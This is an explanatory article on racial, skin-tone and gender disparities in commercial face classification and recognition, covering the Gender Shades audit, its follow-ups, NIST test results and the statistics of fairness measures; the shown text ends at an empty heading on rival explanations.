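### Why skin type and not race

Buolamwini and Gebru compared skin types rather than races because racial labels are a poor guide to how people look in photographs. A test on lighter-skinned Black Americans could miss errors that affect darker-skinned ones, and racial categories differ between countries and change over time. They also chose skin type because default camera settings tend to expose lighter skin better, and an underexposed or overexposed image of a face loses detail that a program might need.

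Gender Shades first used the six Fitzpatrick skin types to check two existing test sets, while acknowledging that the scale is skewed towards lighter skin. IJB-A, which the US government released in 2015, contained 500 public figures, of whom 79.6 per cent had lighter skin and only 22 were darker-skinned women. In Adience, a collection made for testing gender and age classification, 86.2 per cent of the people had lighter skin. NIST had tested gender classifiers in 2015 using country of origin in place of ethnicity, but none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean.

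### The parliamentarians

Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament, and most of their people have skin tones towards the light or dark end of the range. Politicians were also convenient because governments publish their names and photographs under permissive licences.

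Three annotators, including Buolamwini and Gebru, labelled each person's gender and Fitzpatrick skin type. A surgical dermatologist, Helen Raynham, then decided the final skin types. The annotators judged gender from names, titles such as Mr and Ms, and appearance. The gender labels therefore record how people were perceived, since nobody asked them how they identified.

For the main comparison, Buolamwini and Gebru called types I to III "lighter" and types IV to VI "darker". They expected some labels to be wrong by one step because the dermatologist was working from photographs. Such an error changes a person's group only if it confuses types III and IV.

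The portraits were easy for software to analyse because most people faced the camera in steady light with a neutral or smiling expression. Buolamwini and Gebru chose them as an optimistic test and expected more errors on everyday photographs.

### Results by group

The audit covered Microsoft's Face API, IBM's Watson Visual Recognition and Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii. Other companies could build these services into their own applications, and each service labelled faces as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru included a Chinese product because earlier research had found that Western and Asian face recognition systems tended to do better on people from their own regions. None of the companies' documentation gave accuracy figures on a standard test of gender classification.

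The table shows the percentage of each group that each product mislabelled in April and May 2017.

| Group | People | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 318 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Everyone | 1,270 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |

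All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. The gaps are too large to be due to chance, as the margin of error on Microsoft's 20.8 per cent error rate for this group is only about 5 percentage points either way. For women with type VI skin, the darkest, MIT News reports error rates of 46.5 and 46.8 per cent for two of the products, close to the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

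The effect of skin type differed between men and women. Face++ mislabelled darker-skinned men no more often than lighter-skinned men, and less often than lighter-skinned women. The results therefore do not show that all three products were less accurate for darker-skinned people of both sexes.

Some of the difference in error rates between women and men may come from where the companies set the threshold between the two labels. A classifier that labels doubtful faces male will make few mistakes on men and many on women. Face++ seems to have done this, mislabelling 21.3 per cent of all women and 0.7 per cent of all men. But a large gap by skin type remains when the error rates for women and men are averaged. The averages for darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people are 17.6 and 3.4 per cent for Face++, 13.4 and 0.9 per cent for Microsoft, and 23.4 and 3.7 per cent for IBM. A different threshold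 might have narrowed these gaps, but Buolamwini and Gebru criticised the companies for not letting customers change it.

### How an average hides the gap

A product's overall error rate depends on who is in the test as well as on how good the product is:

overall error = sum of (each group's share of the test set × its error rate)

For Microsoft on the parliamentarians, the calculation is

(0.213 × 20.8) + (0.250 × 6.0) + (0.233 × 1.7) + (0.303 × 0.0) = 6.3 per cent

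Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 per cent of the people and about 70 per cent of the errors. In IJB-A, by contrast, 4.4 per cent of the people were darker-skinned women, 16.0 per cent darker-skinned men, 20.2 per cent lighter-skinned women and 59.4 per cent lighter-skinned men. With the same error rates for each group, that mix gives

(0.044 × 20.8) + (0.160 × 6.0) + (0.202 × 1.7) + (0.594 × 0.0) = 2.2 per cent

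With IJB-A's mix of people, Microsoft's error rate would have been 2.2 per cent. The company could have advertised nearly 98 per cent accuracy without improving its software, which would still have given one darker-skinned woman in five the wrong label. The 2.2 per cent shows only the effect of changing the mix of people. The product's actual error rate on IJB-A could have been different, because those photographs vary more in pose and lighting than the audit's.

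The older test set included only 22 darker-skinned women, too few to measure their error rate precisely even if results had been reported for each group. An error rate of about 21 per cent would have had a margin of error of roughly 17 points.

Averages over skin type alone can also hide differences between women and men. Face++ had an error rate of 16.5 per cent on darker-skinned people overall, but it mislabelled about a third of the women and almost none of the men.

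### Accuracy under another name

Buolamwini and Gebru list each group's result as its "PPV", or positive predictive value. For the label "female", this term normally means the share of people labelled female who are women. That can be very different from accuracy for women, which is the share of women whom the software labels female.

IBM's results for darker-skinned people show which of the two the paper gives. If its error rates are shares of each group, IBM labelled 94 of the 271 women male and 177 correctly, and labelled 38 of the 318 men female. The two measures are then

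accuracy for women = 177 / 271 = 65.3 per cent

predictive value of "female" = 177 / (177 + 38) = 82.3 per cent

For IBM's product and darker-skinned women, the paper gives 65.3 per cent as the PPV and 82.3 per cent as the "true positive rate", which is another name for accuracy within a group. The two names are swapped. Taken literally, they lead to a contradiction, because one set of figures implies that IBM's product labelled about 118 darker-skinned men female and the other implies that it labelled 80. The mistake does not affect the main finding that the product labelled 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women male.

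### The South African photographs

In the full test set, skin type almost coincides with continent. All but about eight of the 271 darker-skinned women sat in African parliaments. The European portraits also tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose, so the software might have done worse on African politicians because of these differences in the photographs.

Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking at South Africa alone. Its parliament had the widest range of skin types, its portraits had a resolution comparable to the European ones, and their pose and lighting were the most consistent of the six countries. The percentages mislabelled were similar to those in the full set:

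| South African group | People | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 154 | 23.8 | 36.0 | 33.1 |
| Darker-skinned men | 192 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 5.7 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 27 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 64 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 |

There are only 27 lighter-skinned women in the group, so a product that made no errors on them could still have a true error rate of up to about 10 per cent. One of the zero error rates is also doubtful, because other figures in the paper's table imply that Face++ labelled two of these women male, which would be an error rate of about 7 per cent. Even so, the error rates for darker-skinned women are far higher, and differences between parliaments' photographs cannot explain this.

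The comparison within one parliament is less effective at ruling out problems with exposure. A photographer who uses the same camera settings for everyone may capture lighter faces well and lose detail in darker ones. Buolamwini and Gebru say that the quality of the camera readings does not appear to explain their results, but this comparison cannot fully establish that.

The audit cannot separate the effect of skin colour from the effects of other facial features. Buolamwini and Gebru warn that "darker skin alone may not be fully responsible for misclassification". They suggest that dark skin may be correlated with face shapes or kinds of gender presentation that were rare in the photographs used to train the software. Other researchers later tested this explanation by editing the skin tone in photographs.

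### Gender labels and face recognition

Press reports, including Quartz's *Why IBM abandoned its facial recognition program* (2020), described the audit as a test of "commercial facial recognition software". The Security Industry Association, a trade group, objects in *What Science Really Says About Facial Recognition Accuracy and Bias Concerns* (last updated July 2026) that the audit tested software for labelling people, not software for matching them.

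The 34.7 per cent figure is a rate of error in gender classification, not of mistaken identity. Buolamwini told MIT News that developers use the same data-driven methods for both tasks, which is a good reason to look for similar gaps in recognition. The 2018 paper called for separate tests of detection, identification and verification.

In *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?*, Qiu, Albiero and colleagues (2021) tested whether photographs that gender classifiers get wrong also cause errors in face recognition systems. They ran about 127,000 police-style photographs of African American and white men and women through three gender classifiers and two recognition systems.

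When two photographs showed different people and the classifier had mislabelled the gender of just one, the pair tended to get a slightly lower similarity score than other pairs. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because the software treated one face as male and the other as female. Pairs with two wrong labels usually scored higher, but they were rare. Overall, a photograph with a wrong gender label was slightly less likely to be part of a false match.

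The reverse was true of false non-matches. People with at least one mislabelled photograph had lower average similarity scores between their own photographs, so a system would fail to recognise them more often.

Errors in gender classification therefore do not lead to recognition errors in any simple way. Qiu and colleagues made these comparisons within each group, such as African American women, so the comparisons do not show whether one group has more false matches than another.

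### Labels made from photographs

Another objection is that nobody measured the parliamentarians' skin colour. Krishnapriya and colleagues found that raters often disagree about Fitzpatrick types in photographs. A dermatologist is more qualified to judge skin type, but still sees only the colours the camera recorded.

Random mislabelling would probably have made the gap look smaller. Suppose a product's true error rate were 30 per cent for darker-skinned women and 2 per cent for lighter-skinned women. If a tenth of the women in each labelled group belonged in the other, the measured rates would be 27.2 and 4.8 per cent. The choice of countries also limited the number of doubtful cases, since all the members from Senegal and Rwanda were in the darker group and all those from Iceland were in the lighter one.

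Systematic bias in the skin-type labels would be more serious than random error. An underexposed portrait could make a woman look darker to the dermatologist and also make her face harder to classify. The resulting error would then appear to be due to her skin colour rather than the photograph. This could affect women near the boundary between the lighter and darker groups, but it is unlikely to have produced gaps of 19 to 29 percentage points between them.

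### The follow-up audit

The Security Industry Association also calls the results obsolete because the products date from 2017. Buolamwini and Gebru sent their findings to the three companies in December 2017 and named the companies publicly the following February. IBM replaced the tested version with a new one 66 days after receiving the findings, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Buolamwini and Raji (2019) ran the same photographs through the new versions on 21 August 2018. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, a small face recognition company, which the first audit had not included. The table gives the percentage of darker-skinned women mislabelled in each audit, and the gap in percentage points between the worst- and best-classified groups in the second audit.

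| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 | 31.4 |

The products from the first audit had improved most on darker-skinned women and hardly at all on lighter-skinned men, whose error rates were already low. Overall error fell by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points, so the companies reduced the gap without lowering overall accuracy. Both audits used the same photographs, so the improvement also shows that photo quality had not made darker-skinned women impossible to classify.

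These error rates exclude photographs in which the software found no face. A product could therefore miss many dark faces without raising its error rate, although this was one of the faults that had prompted Buolamwini's research.

The follow-up does not prove that the audit caused the improvement, as a commentary in Communications of the ACM points out. Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson, told MIT News in February 2018 that the company had been working on its new model for eight or nine months and that the model was not specifically a response to the paper. If so, IBM started well before it received the findings. Amazon and Kairos are a weak comparison group because nobody had tested their products on these photographs in 2017, and those products may have been improving too. However, IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions.

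### IBM's figure of 3.5 per cent

IBM published its own version of the audit, which tested its new model on photographs it had gathered itself, because Buolamwini and Gebru had not yet shared theirs with any company. It reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women, compared with about 35 per cent for the old model in the original audit. The Security Industry Association presents this as a challenge to the original result, but a low error rate for the new model would not show that Buolamwini and Gebru had mismeasured the old one.

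IBM had also counted only the labels in which its software had at least 99 per cent confidence. Buolamwini and Raji counted every label and found an error rate of 17 per cent for the new model. Leaving out uncertain cases can greatly lower the reported error rate. Suppose a classifier labels 100 women and gets 17 wrong. If 15 of the wrong labels and 25 of the correct ones fall below the confidence threshold, the reported error rate is 2 out of 60, or 3.3 per cent.

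The stricter method would suit a customer who discards uncertain labels, but a customer who uses every label would see an error rate closer to 17 per cent. IBM's 2017 product gave its lowest confidence scores to darker-skinned women, so a confidence threshold would probably exclude more of them than of any other group.

### What the companies changed

IBM and Microsoft both attributed their improvements largely to better training data. Puri said that IBM's new model used a different neural network and half a million images of a more balanced mix of people. In June, Fortune (2018) reported Microsoft's announcement of its improvements and suggested that the original training set had contained too few photographs of darker-skinned women. Neither company released its data, so outsiders could not check how much the data had contributed.

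To collect more varied faces, IBM assembled a dataset called Diversity in Faces from photographs that people had posted on Flickr under Creative Commons licences. But those people had not agreed to the use of their faces in face recognition research.

In June 2020, during protests against racism and police violence in the United States, IBM left the facial recognition market. Quartz traces IBM's decision partly to Gender Shades. Amazon paused police use of its facial recognition software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell its software to police until there was a federal law on the technology. All three decisions concerned facial recognition, which the audit had not tested.

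Microsoft also decided to stop offering gender classification. *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, published by the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, quotes the company's decision not to support a general-purpose system that "purports to infer" gender, age or emotional states from a face. That objection is to inferring such things from faces at all, so more accurate labels would not answer it. Other companies continued to sell gender classification. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) tested classifiers from Amazon and Clarifai and reported that both were less accurate for people with Down syndrome than for a comparison group.

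### Newer results by skin tone

The most recent detailed results for gender classifiers by skin tone appear to be those of Qiu and colleagues from 2021. Before their work on recognition, they ran the parliamentarians' photographs through products from Microsoft and Amazon, and through an open-source classifier that they had trained themselves. The percentages mislabelled were:

| Group | Microsoft | Amazon | Open-source |
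|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 4.1 | 3.3 | 19.6 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.6 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 31.4 to 3.3 per cent in under three years. Microsoft's product now did worst on darker-skinned men. The open-source classifier was about as inaccurate on darker-skinned women as Microsoft's had been in 2017, although it scored 96.25 per cent on a mixed set of faces held back from its training data.

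Qiu and colleagues caution that the companies may have trained their products on the parliamentarians' photographs, which were available by then. If so, good results on those photographs would not show that the products had improved on other faces. The police-style photographs are a useful check, although they are sorted by race rather than skin tone. On these, Amazon mislabelled 7.1 per cent of African American women and 0.5 per cent of white men, while Microsoft mislabelled 3.7 and 0.2 per cent. The products had evidently improved on more than one set of photographs, but they still mislabelled African American women far more often than white men.

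The original audit is now difficult to repeat. The Algorithmic Justice League no longer distributes the portraits because European data protection law covers many of them. It has instead released the labels that the three products returned in 2017. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible replacement built at Sony AI. The dataset contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, all of whom consented. It includes their Fitzpatrick skin tones and the pronouns they chose for themselves. According to *FHIBE*, a summary of the project on Springer Nature Communities, the models tested on the dataset tended to do better on people with lighter skin, though this varied by model and task. The tasks included face detection and verification but not gender classification on its own.

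Researchers still use gender classifiers without checking their accuracy by skin tone. *My Kind of Woman* (2024) compared Amazon's classifier with two open-source ones, DeepFace and InsightFace, but grouped faces by ethnicity and attractiveness rather than skin tone. Amazon's classifier was consistently accurate overall, while DeepFace made many more errors on women rated unattractive than on those rated attractive.

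*Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) used DeepFace to label 8,100 computer-generated images of people at work. One of the researchers checked 50 of the images by eye and agreed with the software on 48. The researchers acknowledge that DeepFace's accuracy varies with skin tone and that the sample was small. If five of the 50 images showed darker-skinned women and both errors were among them, the error rate for that group would be 40 per cent, despite 96 per cent agreement overall.

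## How face recognition errors differ between groups

Face recognition software can make more false matches for one group than for another but fewer false non-matches, so calling it "less accurate" for a group means little without saying which error is more common.

### One threshold for everyone

A hypothetical system scores pairs of photographs from 0 to 1,000. When it compares different people in group A, the scores form a bell curve with an average of 300 and a standard deviation of 50, so about two-thirds fall between 250 and 350. Group B's curve has the same shape but an average of 325. The two curves overlap by about 80 per cent.

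The owner sets the match threshold at 500, which is 4 standard deviations above group A's average and 3.5 above group B's. The share of a bell curve beyond those points is about 1 in 31,600 for group A and 1 in 4,300 for group B, so group B's false match rate is about seven times group A's. If group B's average were 350, its rate would be 1 in 740, or 43 times group A's. A modest shift in the average multiplies false matches because they come only from the far end of the curve, which thins out quickly.

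Scores for photographs of the same person may also differ between groups. If they average 600 in group A and 625 in group B, with the same standard deviation as before, a system with a threshold of 500 wrongly rejects 2.3 per cent of same-person pairs in group A and 0.6 per cent in group B. Group B therefore has more false matches but fewer false non-matches.

| Group | Threshold | False match rate | False non-match rate |
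|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 1 in 31,600 | 2.3% |
| B | 500 | 1 in 4,300 | 0.6% |
| B, with its own threshold | 525 | 1 in 31,600 | 2.3% |

Researchers often plot the false non-match rate against the false match rate as the threshold varies, with one curve for each group. In this example the two curves would be identical, because group A's error rates at any threshold match group B's at a threshold 25 points higher. A reader would see a single line and conclude that the system treats the groups equally.

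In practice, systems apply the same threshold to every group. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a guide to the agency's test results, notes that a system usually cannot adjust itself to the person in the photograph. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, criticise most academic studies for comparing groups at equal false match rates instead of at the same threshold. Such comparisons hide differences in false matches and misstate the false non-match rates that people would experience.

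### NIST's 2019 study

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka carried out the largest early test of recognition software by demographic group. They ran 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people through 189 algorithms from 99 developers. Most of the algorithms were commercial prototypes. The photographs came from four US government collections: police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Those in the first three collections mostly met official portrait standards, but border officers took those in the fourth quickly and in worse conditions.

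All four collections recorded sex and age, but only the mugshot collection recorded race. For the other three, the researchers used country of birth. They limited the analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration, where birthplace might be a reasonable stand-in for race.

False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. In the immigration application photographs, the rates were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for those born in Eastern Europe. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates. Rates were also elevated for African American and Asian people, though the order varied with sex and algorithm. Women had more false matches than men, but this difference was smaller than the differences between races. Children and elderly people had more false matches than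 middle-aged adults.

Differences in false non-match rates were much smaller, usually less than threefold, and varied with the type of photograph. With mugshots, white and African American people had the lowest rates. With border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others, especially if they were older. Grother and colleagues attribute this difference to image quality, because police took the mugshots with equipment standardised to photograph people of all races well.

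Some algorithms had small gaps. Several from Chinese companies had low false match rates on East Asian faces. A few developers also submitted highly accurate search algorithms with no detectable group difference in false positives, the wrong candidates that a search returns. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, cites this as evidence that the most accurate identification algorithms have "undetectable" differences between groups. NIST's finding is narrower, since it covers only some developers and only false positives, but it does show that large gaps are avoidable.

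The widest gaps appear when testers combine region, sex and age. The software vendor Verihubs cites an example from a 2022 NIST report in which, at the same threshold, the false match rate was 1 in 25,000 for Polish men aged 35 to 50 and about 1 in 35 for Nigerian women aged 65 and over, some 700 times higher. The report also found that false non-match rates varied more between algorithms than between groups, so a buyer who wants fewer wrongful rejections may gain most from choosing a better product.

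### NIST's current results

NIST now publishes continuing results as the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). In *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, Singal (2026) reported in September that different products had taken the lead in one-to-one verification but the gaps between groups remained.

NIST's guide to its database searches, last updated in December 2025, gives some idea of the size of these gaps. Testers use about 858,000 application photographs to search a gallery of lower-quality border photographs of about 350,000 people born in East Asia, South Asia, West Africa or Eastern Europe. In one highlighted result, the false positive identification rate for East Asian women was about 200 times that for East European women. In another, the rate for West African women was about 19 times that for East European women. In a third, no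 group's rate was more than three times that for East European women.

The first two ratios partly reflect how many chances of a false match the gallery offers for each group, since it contains 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. We can roughly remove this effect by dividing each ratio by the relative number of women in the gallery:

East Asian women: 200 / (94,115 / 27,994) = about 60

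West African women: 19 / (10,675 / 27,994) = about 50

The tenfold difference between East Asian and West African women therefore comes mostly from the gallery, but the differences between each of these groups and East European women do not. This calculation assumes that nearly all false matches are with women from the same region, that each woman has a similar number of photographs, and that the software compares faces one pair at a time. NIST warns that some search algorithms work differently and that the rates do not apply to other galleries.

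NIST's one-to-one tests avoid the problem by comparing pairs directly. *FRTE Demographics* divides people into 50 groups by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes, and compares each person only with others in the same group. For each algorithm, the testers choose a threshold that gives an overall false match rate of 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000, and then list the best and worst group rates at that threshold.

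*A Critical Choice*, by the face recognition vendor Paravision, compares the company's results with those of the 25 products that NIST ranked highest on false non-matches. West African women aged 65 to 99 had the highest false match rate in every product except Paravision's, where East European males aged 12 to 20 had the highest rate. Paravision has a commercial interest in the comparison, but its account of the other products agrees with NIST's earlier findings about region, sex and age.

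### Region of birth is not skin tone

NIST did not group people by skin tone in any of these results, although other writers often report them as if it had. For example, *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026) cites the 2019 study for the claim that darker-skinned groups tend to fare worst in many recognition systems. It also cites Gender Shades, which did not test recognition.

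The 2019 false match rates do not rise steadily from light skin to dark. East Asian, West African and East African people had some of the highest rates, and American Indians had the highest in the mugshots. Some Chinese algorithms had low rates on the same photographs of East Asian people that other algorithms often confused. These comparisons do not rule out an effect of skin tone, but testing for one requires measuring skin tone, preferably in people from the same region whose skin tones differ.

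False non-matches are more plausibly linked to skin tone, since NIST says poor lighting or underexposure of dark-skinned people can increase them. But NIST's figures for these errors, too, are grouped by region of birth.

### An identity-verification test that recorded skin tone

In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) asked people about their skin tone. With the General Services Administration, a US government agency, they tested five commercial products that check identity online. Users photograph an identity card and take a selfie, and the product compares the two faces. Between August 2023 and April 2024, 3,991 people tried all five products on their own phones, in random order, without learning whether they had passed.

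Participants chose their own shade on the Monk scale, and the researchers combined the ten shades into three groups (1–3, 4–6 and 7–10). The darkest group had 576 people. Because every participant was using a genuine identity, any rejection counted as an error. The researchers gave the products animal names.

| Product | Wrongly rejected | Limits for any group | Groups outside the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
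| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0–15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4–22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7–19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander (fewer rejections) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3–21.3% | Black, Monk 7–10 (more rejections) |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9–61.3% | None |

Fatima and colleagues consider Marmot and Badger equitable. Hedgehog also kept every group within its limits, but only when it rejected more than half of all genuine users.

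The limits allow for the number of groups in the test. There were 13 overlapping groups: five by race or ethnicity, three by age, three by skin tone and two by gender. If a product treated everyone alike and the researchers tested 13 independent groups separately, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95^13, or 49 per cent. They reduced this risk with a method called bootstrapping, which for each product works as follows:

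1. Calculate the rejection rate for everyone and for each group.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size at random from the participants, putting each person back after each draw, so that some people appear several times and others not at all.
3. Recalculate each group's rate and record only the largest change from the original rates.
4. Repeat the second and third steps 1,000 times.
5. Set the margin at the value that only 2.5 per cent of those largest changes exceed.

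The product fails if any group's rate differs from the overall rate by more than the margin. For Dingo, the overall rate was 15.8 per cent and the margin was 5.5 percentage points, so every group's rate had to be between 10.3 and 21.3 per cent.

This makes it unlikely that chance produced Dingo's higher rejection rates for Black participants and people with darker skin. But the method can easily miss a real difference. Badger could have rejected 22 per cent of the darkest-skinned participants, about one and a half times its overall rate, and still have passed. A margin calculated for that group alone, with 576 people and a rejection rate of 14.3 per cent, would be about 3 percentage points. The shared margin of 7.9 points is much wider because it covers chance variation in every group, and the smallest groups affect it most.

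Badger, Wombat and Hedgehog all had rejection rates for Monk 7–10 close to their upper limits. Each result could be due to chance, but all three point in the same direction as Dingo's, so the problem may affect more than one product. But the same people used all the products, so the results are not independent. If darker-skinned participants happened to have older phones or more worn identity cards, several products might have rejected them more often.

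The results also do not show that face matching caused the wrongful rejections, because a product could reject someone for a blurred photograph, a failed document check or a failed liveness check, which tests whether a live person is in front of the camera. The study did not separate race from skin tone, and many of the Black participants presumably chose darker shades. People who gave up before trying all five products may have had the most difficulty, but the study excluded them. It measured only wrongful rejections, so it cannot show whether impostors could more easily pass as members of some groups.

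### Multimodal language models

General-purpose AI models that accept both text and images can also compare faces. In March 2026, Öztürk and colleagues published a test of nine open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They showed each model pairs of photographs, asked how likely it was, from 0 to 100, that both showed the same person, and used the answer as a similarity score. They excluded one model from the analysis because it gave only two different scores.

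They used two collections of photographs, IJB-C and Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), with ethnicity labels rather than skin tones. The most accurate model was FaceLLM-8B, the only one whose developers had trained it specifically on faces. This table gives its equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common:

| Collection | African | White | East Asian | South Asian |
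|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJB-C | 4.7% | 5.5% | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| RFW | 35.3% | 27.9% | 21.2% | 29.1% |

White people had the highest equal error rate in five of the eight models on IJB-C, but African people had the highest in all eight on RFW. A buyer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which group a model disadvantages, depending on which collection they used. The models were also much less accurate on RFW, probably because it has fewer photographs of each person. IJB-C has about 20 images or video frames on each side of a comparison, and averaging the scores reduces random error.

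The table also understates the gaps, because each group's rate comes from its own threshold. At a single threshold on RFW, FaceLLM-8B's highest group false match rate was 4.76 times its lowest, a difference of 47.8 percentage points, which implies rates of about 60 and 13 per cent. Separate thresholds had hidden much of this difference, as in the example of groups A and B.

None of these models is accurate enough for practical identity checks. The results may not hold for larger models, and they depend on the wording of one question.

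### Ratios, differences and the worst-off group

Testers often reduce the group error rates to a single number. Common choices are:

- the difference between the highest and lowest rates
- the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest
- the ratio of the highest rate to the geometric mean, an average found by multiplying n rates together and taking the nth root
- the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality

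For K groups with error rates e₁ to e_K, Öztürk and colleagues calculate the Gini coefficient as

Gini = sum of |eᵢ − eⱼ| over all i and j / (2K × sum of the rates)

It is 0 when every group has the same rate and approaches 1 when one of many groups has nearly all the errors. Two imaginary products tested on four groups show how far the measures can disagree:

| Measure | Product X | Product Y |
|---|---|---|
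| False matches per 100,000 comparisons, by group | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1,000, 1,100, 1,200, 1,300 |
| Highest minus lowest | 7 | 300 |
| Highest divided by lowest | 8.0 | 1.3 |
| Highest divided by geometric mean | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.38 | 0.05 |

Everyone is better off with product X, although product Y looks fairer on every measure except the difference. The worst-off group has 8 false matches per 100,000 comparisons with product X, while the best-off group has 1,000 with product Y. Öztürk and colleagues saw this pattern in real models. The model with the lowest Gini coefficient on RFW, 0.02, had an equal error rate of 49 per cent, so it was little better than guessing for every group.

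Ratios can also make a small difference look large. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* gives an example from the 2019 mugshot tests, where the false match rate was 0.1 per cent for Black women, 0.025 per cent for Black men and 0.01 per cent for white men. The rate for Black women was ten times that for white men, but the difference was 0.09 percentage points, or 9 extra false matches in 10,000 comparisons. The trade group adds that only four of 116 algorithms had a false match rate above 1 per cent for any race or sex in the mugshots.

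A difference of 0.09 percentage points matters more when the system makes more comparisons. In a one-to-one check, an impostor gets only a few attempts. But in a search of 1,000 people, all from the same group as the person in the photograph, the chance of at least one false match is 10 per cent at a false match rate of 0.01 per cent and 63 per cent at a rate of 0.1 per cent. A limit of one per cent is also very lenient, at more than 300 times the overall rate NIST now uses to set its one-to-one thresholds.

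The ratio of the worst-off group's error rate to the best-off group's is undefined when the best-off group has no errors. Paravision reports that its own product had no errors for its best-off group and the lowest worst-group error rate among the products it compared. Treating the ratio as infinite would make that product look as unfair as possible.

The error rate for the worst-off group avoids this problem and shows people in that group what to expect, but it leaves out the other groups. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) describes research by the testing company Fime and academic partners that found no single measure reliable. The separate rates for each group are therefore more informative than any summary of them.

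### Why small groups give unreliable rates

If a product wrongly rejects 5 of 50 people in a group, the measured rate is 10 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 22 per cent. With 500 wrongful rejections among 5,000 people, the range narrows to about 9 to 11 per cent.

False matches are much rarer than this, so testers need far more comparisons. At a rate of 0.00003, they would expect ten false matches in about 333,000 comparisons. Even with ten, the true rate could be half the measured one or nearly double it. Testers can make many comparisons from few photographs, since 1,000 people form 499,500 pairs. But the pairs are not independent. One woman with an unusually typical face could cause dozens of false matches, so the results are less precise than they would be with the same number of independent pairs.

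The multimodal benchmark shows how misleading small groups can be. Its IJB-C sample had about 5,000 comparisons between white people but only 670 between African, 700 between South Asian and 800 between East Asian people. If a model's real false match rate were 0.1 per cent for every group, there would be a 51 per cent chance of no false matches among the 670 African comparisons, even if all of them involved different people. The chance of no false matches in at least one of the three smaller groups is about 86 per cent, and the ratio of the highest to the lowest false match rate would then be infinite.

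Öztürk and colleagues report an infinite ratio between ethnic groups for every model that reached this false match rate on IJB-C. The absolute differences were only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points. These ratios are not evidence of unfairness, because a perfectly even model would probably have produced the same result.

Comparing the best and worst of many groups exaggerates differences that arise by chance. If 50 groups had the same true rate and testers expected ten false matches in each, chance alone would typically produce about 18 in the worst group and 4 in the best, a ratio of more than four. The hundredfold gaps in NIST's much larger collections are too big to explain this way, but a twofold or threefold gap in a small test may be due to chance alone.

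### What the ISO standard requires

The international standard for this kind of testing is ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024. According to Öztürk and colleagues, it calls for reporting differences and ratios between groups for both false match and false non-match rates, but does not prescribe a single measure of fairness. According to NIST's guide, the standard requires the Gini coefficient and the ratio of the highest rate to the geometric mean. The two accounts are compatible if the standard requires several measures and treats none of them as decisive.

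In *Summarizing Demographic Differentials*, a presentation given while the standard was in preparation, Grother (2022) suggested that software designers could use summary measures as targets. The risk is that designers who target only the summary could improve it without reducing errors for any group. For example, the developer of product X could reduce its Gini coefficient from 0.38 to zero by raising the other three groups' false match rates to that of the worst-off group, 8 per 100,000.

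## Whether skin tone causes the errors

Many face recognition products have different error rates for groups that differ in skin tone. This does not show that darker skin causes the errors, because the groups also differ in other ways that could cause them. A BBC caption based on this inference read "Face recognition tech is less accurate the darker your skin tone". Krishnapriya and colleagues, who quote the caption, knew of no research conclusively showing that darker skin was a main cause. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* points out that NIST's 2019 report listed "analyze cause and effect" among the things it had not done.

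### Rival explanations

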